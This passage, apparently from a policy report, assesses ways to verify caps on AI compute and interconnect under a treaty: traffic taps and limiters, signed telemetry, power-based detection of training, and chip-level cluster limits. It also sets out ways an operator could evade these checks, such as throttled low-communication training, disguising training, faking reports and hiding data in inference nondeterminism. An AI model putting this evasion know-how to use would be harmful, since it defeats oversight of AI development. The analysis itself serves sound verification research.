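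The first figure is low because requests and answers take up little bandwidth. A site with 200,000 accelerators would send out about 600 gigabits per second. Cankaya multiplies that by 100 to be safe and arrives at 150 FPGAs at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers, which convert between light and electrical signals, at $450 each. The total is $885,000, compared with an estimated $9.3 billion for Colossus 1, a data centre that xAI built with similar equipment.

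Recording all traffic between blocks of accelerators is infeasible, because one block of 256 can exchange over 200 terabits per second with the others. Cankaya proposes putting a splitter on each of the 256 fibres and connecting the splitters to an optical switch. The switch would link one randomly chosen fibre at a time to an FPGA, which would fingerprint about 0.01% of the traffic. This would cost around $25,000 for a block worth $12 million. The operator can't predict which moments will be sampled, and a single captured piece of a gradient is distinctive enough to compare with the training that the operator declared. Monitoring connections deeper inside the block would cost more, mainly because the operator may have to replace optical equipment that leaves too little light for a splitter. The storage figure is less certain than it appears in the table, since an appendix to the same paper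 gives 0.6 to 0.75%.

These figures are calculated from list prices and published designs, and they leave out development, installation and the inspectors who would guard the devices. They are also for a normally wired data centre. On a site with an interconnect limit, the fast links between pods, which are expensive to tap, would be gone, and the verifier would need one tap for each pod's slow link. At Cankaya's prices, one FPGA and two transceivers come to $5,900, or about 0.1% of the cost of a 128-accelerator pod. That is ten times the share he calculates for tapping the building's outside links, but still cheap.

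Stock exchanges have used similar equipment for years. Deutsche Börse, the German exchange operator, has dozens of FPGA-based devices that record and time-stamp all the traffic from traders' computers in its data centre. Cankaya considers this a strong precedent because the traders have reasons to hide what they do and regulators require complete records. It is a good precedent for speed and accuracy, but under an AI treaty the party with the most to hide would own the building where the recorders sit, whereas an exchange runs its own building and can keep traders away from them.

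### Checking the record by repeating the work

Fingerprints are most useful if the verifier can check the data behind them. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, assume a process in which the verifier chooses entries from the log and the operator loads the original data into a separate, closely guarded cluster. That cluster recomputes the hash to confirm that this data crossed the link, then runs the declared model on the recorded requests and compares the new answers with the recorded ones. The verifier learns whether the answers match without reading them.

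Of the four arrangements, only this one checks the content of the traffic. It strengthens the claim that traffic is capped by showing that the permitted bytes were requests and answers. This matters most under a loose cap, which leaves room for other traffic.

The verifier can do this with a fairly small sample. If a fraction p of the entries is false and the verifier checks k entries at random, the chance of finding at least one false entry is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With 3,200 checks, the verifier has a 96% chance of catching an operator that misreports one entry in 1,000, however large the log is. The verifier should choose entries in proportion to their size, or an operator could hide a lot of data in a few very large entries. On a link running at Lucid's cap of 125 MB/s, 0.1% false data amounts to 0.125 MB/s, which equals Scher and Thiergart's cap. A loose cap with regular checks could therefore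 limit hidden traffic about as well as a very tight cap without them, if the checks are reliable.

The weak point of checking recorded traffic by rerunning the model is that a model doesn't always give the same answer twice. Accelerators round numbers slightly differently depending on the order of the calculations, which can change with the number of other requests the machine is handling. These rounding differences occasionally change a word, so the verifier has to tolerate some mismatches, and an operator could hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could still hide 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 accelerators, each writing 2,000 tokens per second, that is 40 megabits (5 megabytes) per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

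The same leftover is much less useful for training across pods. A pod of 128 accelerators would have about 0.003 MB/s of it, one-fortieth of Scher and Thiergart's cap. The problem is therefore severe for a verifier that wants to keep all results of secret work from leaving the building, but fairly mild for one that only wants to keep pods apart. The problem may also shrink, since Cankaya and colleagues point out that inference already gives identical results when the hardware, software and number of simultaneous requests are the same, and that DeepSeek published software in 2026 that makes its V4 model's results repeatable, supposedly with little loss of speed.

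Repeating work to check it demands a lot of the operator, which has to keep everything that its taps fingerprint for as long as the agreement requires. At 96 MB/s, a block of 256 accelerators would produce about 8 terabytes a day. Storing that much data is affordable but raises questions about customers' privacy. The operator also has to log how it ran each request, set aside accelerators for the checks, and put its model weights in a cluster that a rival helps to guard. Lucid Computing concedes that this method can give stronger guarantees than its own limiters and random router, and presents its design as a first phase that could be ready sooner.

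Encryption can block the method. Operators usually hold the keys to traffic inside their own data centres and can store them for later checks. But Nvidia is moving towards accelerators that encrypt their links with keys that even the machine's owner can't read. An operator with such a system could not give the verifier the original data unless the two sides agreed to leave the tapped links unencrypted.

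### How rivals could rely on the same device

The verifier worries that a device on the operator's premises will give false readings, and the operator worries that a device from the verifier will be used to steal secrets or shut down its service. Neither will rely on the other's assurances about what is inside the device.

Keeping the device simple helps with both worries. A limiter adds up packet sizes, and a tap finds the start and end of each message and computes a hash. An FPGA can do either without running any software, which leaves much less to inspect. In Cankaya's scheme, all complicated analysis happens later on other machines. Open designs also help, because each party can study the plans, buy standard parts from several suppliers and take samples apart. But a finished chip may still differ from its published design. A survey of chip-checking methods cited by Cankaya and colleagues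 found that no single method gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

Lucid Computing suggests that each party build its own limiter and that the operator install the two in series on the same link. All traffic has to pass through both, so the lower of the two limits applies, and neither party can raise the cap by tampering with its own device. The operator can encrypt the traffic before it reaches either device. Each party can still stop the traffic entirely, by accident or on purpose, and two devices break down more often than one. Cankaya estimates that a block of 256 accelerators can earn $100,000 a day, so an hour's failure would cost about $4,000. An agreement would need a way to replace a faulty limiter quickly without leaving the link unguarded.

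The verifier's tap has to send something out of the building, so it could leak data even with two devices in series. Cankaya proposes putting a splitter on the tap's outgoing fibre to give the operator a copy of every bit sent to the verifier. The operator already has the original traffic, so it can compute the fingerprints itself and confirm that the message contains nothing else. The splitter doesn't let the operator alter the message. The verifier can then use a processor that only the verifier trusts, so the two countries don't need to agree on a chip factory.

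Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues extend this idea to a complete gateway for a data centre's outside links. Traffic passes through it as follows.

1. The gateway overwrites the parts of each packet's address information that could carry a hidden message. The replacement values have to be unpredictable to keep connections secure, but whichever party chose them could use them to send messages of its own. So the operator's device and the verifier's device each commit to a secret number, reveal it and combine the two. If either number is random, so is the result.
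2. It holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the timing of packets can also carry information.
3. The verifier's processor computes a fingerprint of the contents.
4. The fingerprint leaves through a second timing device, which belongs to the operator, so that the verifier's processor can't send hidden signals either. The operator gets a copy of the fingerprint, and the verifier checks that the timing device didn't change it.

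The gateway is meant to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving the site. It doesn't prevent the work itself or limit hidden messages coming in. A gateway at the edge of the building also wouldn't record traffic between pods, so verifying an interconnect limit would require one at each pod. The design allows for this, and the proposal predicts that large sites will divide some of the processing among pods anyway.

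Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that the gateway is still a design that needs empirical testing. Their simulation of part of it handled about 5 MB/s. They point to earlier devices that cleaned packets in a similar way at 100 gigabits per second, though those devices served a single owner who trusted them. They think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months with one inference server, one gateway and one server for checking the results. Specialists would then have to attack it to test it. The design also depends on the gateway being the only way out of the cluster, which the people who inspect the building would still have to confirm.

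## Remote reporting of network traffic and power use

Servers already count the bytes they send and receive, and data centres already measure their power use. An operator can send these figures to a verifier without letting anyone into the building. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a company's engineers could set up traffic monitoring in a couple of person-weeks, without buying hardware. The weakness is that the figures pass through several machines before they reach the verifier, and the operator owns nearly all of them.

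### From the counter to the verifier

In their design, a reading goes through six stages.

| Stage | What happens | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Counter | The network card adds up the bytes and packets that pass through a port | The operator owns the card |
| Agent | A small program on each node reads the counter and makes the figure available | The verifier supplies the program, but the operator installs and runs it |
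| Database | A separate server collects readings from all nodes and stores them with the time | The operator |
| Alert rule | A program regularly compares the stored readings with a threshold | The verifier sets the threshold, but the program runs on the operator's server |
| Report | The verifier receives a live dashboard, periodic files or both | The verifier specifies the format and frequency, but the operator sends the data |
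| Review | Someone checks that traffic between every pair of nodes stayed below the threshold | The verifier |

The operator could alter a reading at any stage before the last. An alteration at the first stage is the hardest to detect, because the later stages then store and report the false reading as if it were true. If the verifier ran the database, the operator could no longer edit stored readings, but it could still send false ones.

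Other records make falsification harder. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* notes that readings can come from network switches as well as AI chips. A switch counts traffic at the other end of the cable, so an operator would have to change both figures consistently. Cloud companies also keep records for billing and maintenance, including chip-hours, network layout, power draw and bandwidth use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates these records as usable today, although they don't cover accelerators that a company runs for itself. An operator that owns all the equipment could still falsify any of these records, but falsifying several takes more people, and one of them might talk.

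### The test on four accelerators

Sarbakysh and Moskvin built this chain and published their results in July 2026. They connected two nodes in Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two A100 accelerators, over an ordinary Ethernet link that could carry 12,500 MB/s. Prometheus, a widely used open-source database for measurements, took a reading from each node every 15 seconds. The monitor recorded bytes and packets between the nodes, bytes between the chips inside each node, and a running total of bytes between nodes.

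The prohibited work was training two language models across both nodes. One was Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion weights and was trained for 400 steps. The other was a 3.7-billion-weight version of Mixtral, a "mixture-of-experts" model that uses only some of its weights for each token. The type of model made little difference. Both runs averaged 2,000 to 3,000 MB/s between nodes, though another graph in the write-up shows a training average of about 1,000 MB/s. Some of this traffic came from dividing each model's weights among all four accelerators, which meant the nodes had to exchange weights as well as gradients at every step.

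For permitted work, they used the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 to answer written questions, and they also generated pictures and five-second videos. They then tried to hide a training run from the monitor by using DiLoCo, a training method that needs little communication between nodes. Each of the two nodes trained its own copy of Llama 3.1 8B for 500 steps before they averaged their changes.

| Work | Traffic between nodes (MB/s) |
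|---|---|
| Conventional training | 2,000 to 3,000 on average |
| DiLoCo training | Almost none, with spikes of about 150 to 200 |
| Image generation | Peaks of about 0.7 |
| Video generation | Less than for images, with longer gaps between bursts |
| Text inference | About 0.01 on average |

DiLoCo cut the total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but the monitor still flagged the run. Its traffic spikes were at least 150 times the proposed limit of 1 MB/s. The graphs average readings over five minutes, so the actual bursts were probably shorter and faster than the spikes suggest.

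The monitor has two alert thresholds, 1 MB/s and 2 GB in an hour. The hourly limit is stricter for steady traffic because it works out to an average of about 0.56 MB/s. Text inference on the test cluster used about 36 MB an hour, less than 2% of the hourly limit. A single DiLoCo exchange for Llama 3.1 8B would trigger an alert, since one set of weight changes is 16 GB at two bytes per weight, eight times the hourly limit.

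An operator could avoid the alarm by sending data more slowly. At 2 GB an hour, the DiLoCo run's 100 GB would take 50 hours to send. This is a real gap in detection for a model with 8 billion weights, but it shrinks quickly as models grow. One uncompressed exchange for DeepSeek-R1 would take about 28 days at the same rate. The test didn't include throttled exchanges, compressed updates or newer versions of DiLoCo, and its designers call their attempt at evasion naive.

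The paper also acknowledges other limits, including the tiny cluster, the small models, the unmonitored ports and the risk of falsified reports. Data moved between the chips in a node at about 32,000 MB/s, roughly a twentieth of the speed in a well-equipped server. The tests used prepared jobs rather than the workload of a working data centre. They left out the small experiments that take up much of a real developer's computing time, as well as non-AI work such as weather simulation.

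The experiment therefore gives good evidence that ordinary tools can measure the gap between training and inference when the operator is honest. It does not show whether they would work with a dishonest operator, because someone willing to run DiLoCo in secret would presumably also be willing to edit a database.

### What signed reports can and cannot prove

Signing the reports makes the figures harder to edit. The measuring device signs each report with a secret key, and changing a figure afterwards invalidates the signature. But signing doesn't protect against a figure that was already false when the device signed it.

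Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, describe other protections that this kind of reporting needs. They study readings from accelerators, but the same reasoning applies to a network card. The monitoring program must get its figure from the hardware by a route that the operator's software can't interfere with. Each signed report must include a fresh random number from the verifier, or the operator could save the reports from a quiet week of inference and resend them during a training run. The device must also prove that it is running the approved monitoring program, because a modified one could label everything as permitted. Rahman and Tajdari treat these protections, which depend on functions built into the chips, as requirements for future hardware.

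With these measures in place, a verifier could be confident that a particular port sent 1.1 GB in the past hour, but would still not know whether the same server had another port. The verifier would not expect reports from a link it didn't know about, so it would not notice that they were missing.

The verifier can detect some gaps in the reports indirectly. If inspectors have listed every port in a pod, the verifier can require a report from each one at every interval and ask about any that are missing. It can also check that every byte sent by a listed port either arrives at another listed port or leaves over the declared external link. If a pod's servers send 50 GB more than the listed ports and the external link account for, some of the data has gone to a device that isn't on the list. But a private cable between two unlisted ports would not change these totals. Signed reports can therefore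 help show that traffic on declared links is capped, but people still have to examine the cables to confirm that no other links exist.

### Counting chips by their power use

Power has a large advantage over traffic counts because the verifier can measure it without help from the operator's computers. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham point out that inspectors could add a meter to the power feed of an existing data centre and secure it against tampering. But a power figure the operator reports from its own equipment has the same weaknesses as any other self-report.

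Power readings are most convincing when they are close to zero. Scher and Thiergart suggest using a data centre's power draw, and perhaps thermal imaging, to confirm an emergency shutdown. The verifier also needs to know about any on-site generators and batteries, which could keep machines running after the main supply is off. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a thermal camera gives much the same information as a meter, but less precisely and with a delay. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that infrared images taken from a distance can help find undeclared data centres.

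Counting accelerators by their power use is harder on a working site. An H100 uses about one kilowatt, including its share of the surrounding equipment, so an undeclared server with eight of them adds about 8 kilowatts. That is 6% of the power of a full pod of 128 accelerators, but only 0.1% of a 7.5-megawatt hall's supply. A meter on each pod is therefore far more useful than one on the building, though even a pod's power use can vary by more than 6% as customers come and go.

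Idle accelerators are even harder to notice. Kimpson and colleagues found that an idle A100 drew between 63 and 96 watts, depending partly on how recently it had been used. At that rate, an undeclared pod of 128 A100s would draw only 8 to 12 kilowatts while idle.

Energy use is also a poor measure of the amount of computation. On the A100, one operation used between 0.8 and 19.5 trillionths of a joule, a factor of about 25. Most of the difference came from the number format, since calculating with short, imprecise numbers takes much less energy than calculating with long, precise ones. An operator could do its declared work with as little energy as possible and use the energy it saved for undeclared work.

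Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much hidden work a power meter could fail to rule out, even if the meter were perfect and the declared work really took place. The worst case was 116% of the accelerator's maximum output in the declared number format, which is more than 100% because the hidden work might use a faster format. Real schedules may never reach this upper bound, but one they constructed hid at least 41%. The most demanding set of extra checks, including rerunning the declared work under observed conditions, lowered the upper bound to 5.9%, which is still the output of seven or eight accelerators in a pod of 128.

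### Telling training from inference

An interconnect limit doesn't prevent training inside a single pod, so a verifier may also want to know what kind of work each pod is doing. Scher and Thiergart doubted that power readings could show this, because they thought a state could disguise training as inference, for example by running it 20% slower. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, written in April 2026, cites a classifier that identified training in 95% of cases, but notes that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against deliberate disguise. It also found no published false-alarm rate for power-based detection. Several studies later that year supplied figures for both.

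The broadest of these is by Rahman and Tajdari. They made 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work on nine models of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. Once a second, they recorded nine readings that the chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use, clock speed and traffic to the rest of the server. They then used labelled examples to build a classifier that decides whether each 30-second stretch was training. It was right 98.2% of the time, finding 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagging 3.06% of everything else.

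They then played both attacker and defender over five rounds, inventing disguises and retraining the program to recognise them. In the last round, an attacker who could study the existing program evaded it up to 94% of the time. After retraining on similar attacks, the program recognised 43 to 87% of the hardest disguises it had not been trained on. It recognised at least 99.6% of runs in which several accelerators trained together, partly because the accelerators had to communicate.

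The false-alarm rate is a bigger problem than the test results suggest. Well over half of the test runs were training, so 97.4% of the alarms were correct. If only 1% of the work on a monitored site were training, the same error rates would produce about three false alarms for every correct one. A verifier would need to look for repeated alarms on the same machines before drawing any conclusion, and even that would be unreliable if one kind of honest work were repeatedly misclassified as training.

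These readings come from the operator's own chips, so the operator could fake them. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this by clamping a current probe around the power cables of one H200. They recorded 930 five-second samples of ordinary work, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI computing. Their program sorted the samples into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that weren't in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power when the chip updates the weights, which happens because memory speed limits that step.

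Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four disguises, which slowed training by 28 to 69%. When they prepared the program with three of the disguises and tested it on the one left out, it detected at least 99% of the samples for three of the four. For the other, a method that updates only a small set of extra weights and hides the updates among long stretches of inference, it detected between 48 and 88%. Adding a rule based on the drop in power raised this to at least 98%.

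Both programs had to learn to recognize training. Scher and Thiergart also suggested a stricter approach, which is to record the power signature of the permitted work and investigate anything that differs from it. An inspector reads the code during the recording, so both sides know what the signature represents. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested this comparison on one H200 running a small language model. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including disguised training. It also caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, typically within three seconds.

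In 8.8 hours of permitted work, Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm. That is a very good result for one accelerator, but if each chip in a pod of 128 had the same rate, the pod would raise about 15 an hour. The method also depends heavily on what the original recording contains. When Kimpson left idle time out of it, the monitor was in alarm almost constantly whenever the chip was idle, which makes the mistake obvious. But when the recording included some training, the monitor could miss hidden training later without any sign of a fault, so the method needs the inspector who reads the code.

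All three studies need readings from individual accelerators. A verifier is more likely to get one meter per row or building, so *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looks for a regular pattern in the total power use. In conventional training, thousands of accelerators calculate and then exchange gradients in step, about once a second, and their power use drops by roughly 30% during each exchange. Inference lacks this pattern because requests arrive at irregular times.

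Their method follows this beat even as it speeds up and slows down. It detected at least 96% of training runs in five-minute samples, with false alarms in 1% of samples. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second largely smooths out the beat, which cut detection to about a third.

A 1% false-alarm rate would still produce about three false alarms a day from every meter, so another test combines all the samples from a run. Its false-alarm rate is meant to stay at about 0.1% however long the verifier watches. The best disguise found, which varied the amount of work in each step, hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute samples. Over a full day, the combined test still caught 87% of these runs. In small-scale training, the disguise nearly doubled the computing needed to reach the same result.

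All of these power traces were simulated, however, and Kimpson and colleagues had to build their own model to produce the inference traces. They also did not model a battery large enough to absorb the swings, which would prevent a meter on the building from detecting the beat. Operators may install such batteries anyway to protect the electricity grid. The verifier would then have to put its meter between the battery and the accelerators, or measure the battery itself.

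| Study | Source of the readings | Training detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | The chip's own counters, on nine GPU models | 98.9% overall, 43 to 87% for the hardest new disguises | 3.06% of other work |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | A current probe on one H200 | At least 98% for every disguise, with the extra rule | Not directly comparable (97% overall accuracy) |
| Kimpson | A current probe on one H200, compared with recordings of permitted work | At least 99.9% of windows | One in 8.8 hours |
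| Kimpson and colleagues | A simulated meter for a whole data centre | At least 96% of undisguised runs | 1% of five-minute samples |

These results are better than Scher and Thiergart expected. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp measured caused slowdowns of more than 20%, and most of them failed. But the strongest results come from single accelerators and fairly small models. A state with a year to prepare could also test its disguises against a copy of the detector, as the attacker did in Rahman and Tajdari's last round.

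### Power swings in step across pods

If several pods train one model together in the conventional way, their power use should rise and fall together. On a shared meter, N pods whose power varies in step produce a swing N times that of one pod, while N pods varying independently produce a swing only about √N times as large as one pod's. For 1,000 pods, those factors are 1,000 and about 32. With a separate meter on each pod, a verifier could also compare the traces directly to see which pods' power moved together.

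The signal is strongest for training that an interconnect limit already makes impractical. Pods behind a slow link can't exchange gradients every second. A low-communication run would let each pod work alone for several minutes, during which the one-second cycles of different pods would drift out of sync. In Scher and Thiergart's example, each pod exchanges 8.1 GB after every 620 seconds of work. Kimpson and colleagues look for cycles of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds in five-minute samples, so their detector can't find a cycle this slow.

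A slower pattern might still be visible. Under Lucid Computing's cap of 125 MB/s, the 8.1 GB exchange would take about 65 seconds, so the participating pods might pause for about a minute every 11 or 12 minutes. Under Scher and Thiergart's cap of 0.125 MB/s, the pause would last 18 hours. A verifier could search hours or days of readings for pauses shared by several pods. Nobody appears to have tested this, and an operator could fill the pauses with ordinary inference or use a method that keeps training during the exchange.

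Activity in separate pods can also rise and fall together for innocent reasons. An operator might start the same bulk job on all of them at midnight, or a surge of users might reach them all at once. Kimpson and colleagues list several kinds of permitted work that follow a regular cycle, including bulk evaluations and groups of servers that only process prompts. Shared swings in activity are therefore a reason to ask questions, and their absence is very weak evidence of compliance.

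### Why power cannot reveal the wiring

A power reading shows how much energy a machine is using but not where its data goes. A calculation uses the same energy whether the result stays in the pod or crosses to the next one. The equipment at the ends of a cable uses very little power compared with the accelerators, and an operator can leave a forbidden cable unplugged at one end until it is needed. Two pods that start identical jobs at the same moment will produce nearly identical traces even if they aren't connected. If pods are joined by a fast link that nobody is using, their traces will look exactly like those of isolated pods.

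Power meters can still help inspectors decide where to look. If a server's power drops to zero for an hour and the repair log has no entry for it, someone may have opened the machine, although adding a cable to a running server wouldn't show up in the power readings. If the power use of several pods rises and falls together every second for days while the counters on their declared links show almost no traffic, either the operator has started the same repetitive job on each pod or the pods are exchanging gradients over an undeclared link. An inspector can find out which by tracing the cables of those few pods.

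## Limits and reports built into the chips

Accelerators could report which other accelerators they are wired to, which power meters can't show. A chip has to exchange data with its neighbours, and it could check their identities first. It could also block any link to a chip in a different pod, so the limit would hold even without an inspector on site.

No accelerator on sale appears to do this. The closest thing to a working example is a demonstration unit that *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) said was being built for less than $5,000. It was meant to be a starting point for other researchers, not a fully secure device.

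### How a fixed set would work

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, by O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, outlines how the chips in RAND's Fixed Set could enforce their own isolation. A pod of 128 chips would go through the steps below, which add some standard cryptography to the paper's outline.

1. Each chip receives a key during manufacture. The key has two matching parts, a private one that never leaves the chip and a public one that anyone may know. The chip uses the private part to sign messages, and anyone with the public part can check the signature.
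2. The manufacturer or a regulator enrols the pod. It lists the 128 public keys, signs the list and loads it into every member. The chips hold the signer's public key in memory that nobody can rewrite, so they accept lists from no one else.
3. Whenever a chip starts, a small protected circuit called a root of trust checks its firmware, the built-in software that controls it. If someone has changed the firmware, the chip doesn't run.
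4. Before opening a fast link, two chips send each other a fresh random number. Each signs the number it receives, and the other compares the signature with the keys on the list.
5. If both signatures match, the chips agree on a temporary encryption key and exchange data at full speed.
6. A chip from outside the pod fails the fourth step. The link stays closed or, in a milder version, runs at a capped rate.

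With O'Gara and colleagues' adjustable cap, each chip verifies the identity of the chips it communicates with, counts them, and communicates with no more than a limit that only a regulator can change. This is more flexible, but capping each chip's neighbours doesn't limit the size of the whole group. Google's TPUs connect directly to only six neighbours each, yet its pods can contain more than 9,000 of them. The cap would therefore also need a shared record of which chips belong to the group, but O'Gara and colleagues point out that individual chips, network cards and switches generally have information only about the devices next to them.

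Both versions must also account for the accelerator's other connection, to the server's ordinary processor, which carries prompts, answers and model weights. O'Gara and colleagues note that an operator could use it to pass data to accelerators elsewhere, though more slowly. On an H100, it can carry about 64,000 MB/s in each direction, roughly 500 times Lucid Computing's cap for an entire pod. A fixed set that controls only the links between accelerators would therefore still let data cross the pod boundary through this connection.

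The chips could also limit their own traffic on this connection, but each chip's allowance would be tiny. Scher and Thiergart's cap of 0.125 MB/s, divided equally among 128 chips, gives each about one kilobyte per second. Legitimate services also use the connection heavily, for example to store conversations in the server's memory. It seems better to put the control on the server's network card, because traffic between a chip and its own server never reaches that card. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) suggest a similar design for early systems, with one custom network card controlling a whole server or a small group of servers.

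### Working out a pod's membership from signed reports

Chips that check their neighbours' identities can also report them. A verifier in another country would send each chip a fresh random number and receive a signed report listing the chip's identity, its firmware version and every chip it had opened a fast link with since the last report. The verifier could then use the reported links to work out the groups, counting chips as part of the same group if they are linked directly or through other chips. For the hall of 1,024 accelerators described earlier, accurate reports would produce eight separate groups of 128.

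If a chip in the third pod had opened a link to one in the fourth, that link alone would merge the two groups into one of 256. Both chips should report the link, so an operator would have to falsify both reports to hide it. If a chip's own report were missing, the chip would still appear in the reports of any neighbours that had been exchanging data with it. Each identity should match one entry in the inventory and appear in only one place.

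Such reports would be strong evidence of pod size. They would also help with continuity, since the verifier could ask for them every hour. They would do less to show that the boundary is closed, because they wouldn't show data leaving through the server. An accelerator without the reporting function wouldn't appear at all, so inspectors would still have to look for undeclared machines. O'Gara and colleagues list remote checking of fixed sets among their open research questions.

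An operator might volunteer for such reporting. Petrie and colleagues suggest that users who can show that their chips are in small clusters with little outside bandwidth might be excused from more detailed checks on what they run. The same reports could show that all the chips bought for a data centre are connected there, which would be evidence that none have been diverted.

In a cooperative audit, the operator could use its existing management software. Nvidia's tools show operators in detail how a cluster is connected. O'Gara and colleagues think this may be the easiest solution for a cooperative operator, but they doubt it could enforce a limit without giving others a cheap way around it.

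### When a chip fails

An unchangeable list is simple to secure, but if an accelerator failed, the remaining members of the pod would reject any replacement, because the replacement's key wouldn't be on their list. At the replacement rate of 0.45% a year that Avellar and Grunewald cite, a pod of 128 would lose about three accelerators in five years, and only about 6% of pods would lose none. The manufacturer could enrol a few spares from the start, but they would count towards the pod limit.

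The alternative is to issue a new list. The operator reports the failure, and the regulator signs a list with the replacement's key in place of the old one. Each list has a higher number than the last, so that chips reject older ones. O'Gara and colleagues describe the same numbering for software licences. The failed chip's key goes on a register of withdrawn keys. The regulator also has to make sure that no key is on two current lists, because a chip whose key was on both could pass data between two pods.

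A site with 10,000 accelerators would need about 45 new lists a year, which is little work. But anyone who obtained the regulator's signing key could enrol chips from several pods in one large group. O'Gara and colleagues also do not say whether pods can accept replacements without creating this vulnerability.

### What the designs need and how long they would take

Petrie and colleagues propose a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. It places a second processor, the "guarantee processor", between the accelerator and everything else, and seals both in an enclosure that erases their secret keys if someone opens it. Because the guarantee processor handles all incoming and outgoing data, its software can apply many rules. One of the simplest is a maximum cluster size. The guarantee processors confirm that they belong to a small enough group and that the group's outgoing bandwidth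 is too low for it to work as part of a larger one.

In the 2024 version, Petrie and colleagues explain how encrypted links could enforce such a limit, and compare the result to RAND's Fixed Set. Data is encrypted before it leaves the accelerator, and only members of the group receive the keys to read it. An outsider could still receive the data over an undeclared cable but could not read it. This is attractive for an interconnect limit because the verifier no longer has to trust the switches and cables.

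Encryption takes computing power. An H100's fast links can move 900 gigabytes per second, and Petrie and colleagues estimate that encrypting each byte takes about 60 operations. That comes to 5.4 × 10^13 operations per second, or roughly 3% of what the chip can do in a low-precision format. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, and it leaves out the work of proving who sent the data. Dedicated circuits would avoid most of the loss. The H100 has them for its connection to the server but would probably need more for its links to other accelerators. If chipmakers didn't add them, the chips could challenge one another at random times to prove their identity, which would take less computing power but be less secure.

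Companies may build some of this hardware anyway, because their customers want to protect their models from theft. As Cankaya noted, Nvidia is moving towards encrypted links between accelerators, and Petrie and colleagues report that Amazon is working on network cards that encrypt all traffic between servers. A regulator would still need some control over which chips receive the encryption keys.

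Other designs could be ready sooner but are less secure. James Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a firmware update that would disable a chip unless it had a current licence from a regulator. Existing chips could support this within a year if they have certain fairly common security features. The licence would control whether a chip runs, but not which other chips it connects to. Scher and Thiergart think one version of FlexHEG could be ready in under two years and then fitted to existing chips.

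| Design | New silicon or firmware | Stated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster-management software | Neither | Available now |
| Firmware licences | New firmware, if the chip has suitable security features | Within a year |
| Retrofitted FlexHEG | A second processor beside existing chips | Under two years to design and test |
| Full FlexHEG with a maximum cluster size | A second processor and an enclosure, possibly with changes to the accelerator | A goal of two to four years, set in 2024 |
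| Encrypted interconnect | New silicon, unless the chip can already encrypt its fast links | Same as full FlexHEG, which includes it |
| Fixed Set or adjustable cap | Protected keys and a root of trust, plus new firmware | Several years if the chip's design has to change |

Several of these figures are goals, and some of the dates have already passed. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argued in 2025 that the technology would be most useful if it could be deployed by 2027. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a slower estimate for full on-chip mechanisms. Leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and it would take four more years for enough of the chips to be in use. If work began at the end of 2026, enough would be in use between 2032 and 2034.

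### The export rule of October 2022

Governments have limited the speed of links between AI chips at least once. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips that both exceeded a threshold for computing performance and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, counting traffic in each direction.

Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Within weeks the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same computing performance but links of 400 gigabytes per second. It later sold the H800, a version of the H100 with links cut from 900 gigabytes per second to 400. Nvidia said customers could not reprogram the A800 to exceed the limit.

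In October 2023, the department dropped the bandwidth condition. The revised rule used total computing performance and performance relative to the chip's size, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. As a result, Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had far less computing performance than the H100 but the same link bandwidth of 900 gigabytes per second, which was more than the A800 or H800 had.

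The precedent shows that a manufacturer can quickly build slower links into a product, and that the rule needs no inspectors in the buyer's data centre. It also shows that such a limit achieves little if it applies to the wrong links. The 2022 rule slowed traffic between accelerators within a server, traffic that an interconnect limit would leave alone. It did not limit how many servers a buyer could connect or slow the ordinary network between them. Even the reduced links of one H800 could carry well over 1,000 times what Lucid would allow a whole pod. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, and by the estimate in MIRI's draft treaty, that run used three times the computation the treaty would allow for any model.

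A limit set at the factory is also hard to revise. The 2023 rule stopped new sales of the H800 but did not affect those already in China. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2023), a Washington think tank, noted that the controls fix a performance threshold while chips outside China keep improving, with performance per dollar doubling about every two years. Improvements in low-communication training would create the same problem for an interconnect limit. A fixed set sold with a cap of 125 MB/s would keep that cap for its working life, even if researchers learned a year later how to train over links that slow.

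### Tampering by a state

A chip-level limit depends on secrets inside hardware that the operator owns. If the operator is a state, it can take apart as many chips as it likes. The best secure enclosures on the market are very hard to open undetected, according to Petrie and colleagues, but they protect small security processors that give off much less heat than an accelerator. It isn't clear whether a state could defeat these enclosures, or how much it would cost to defeat each one after the first.

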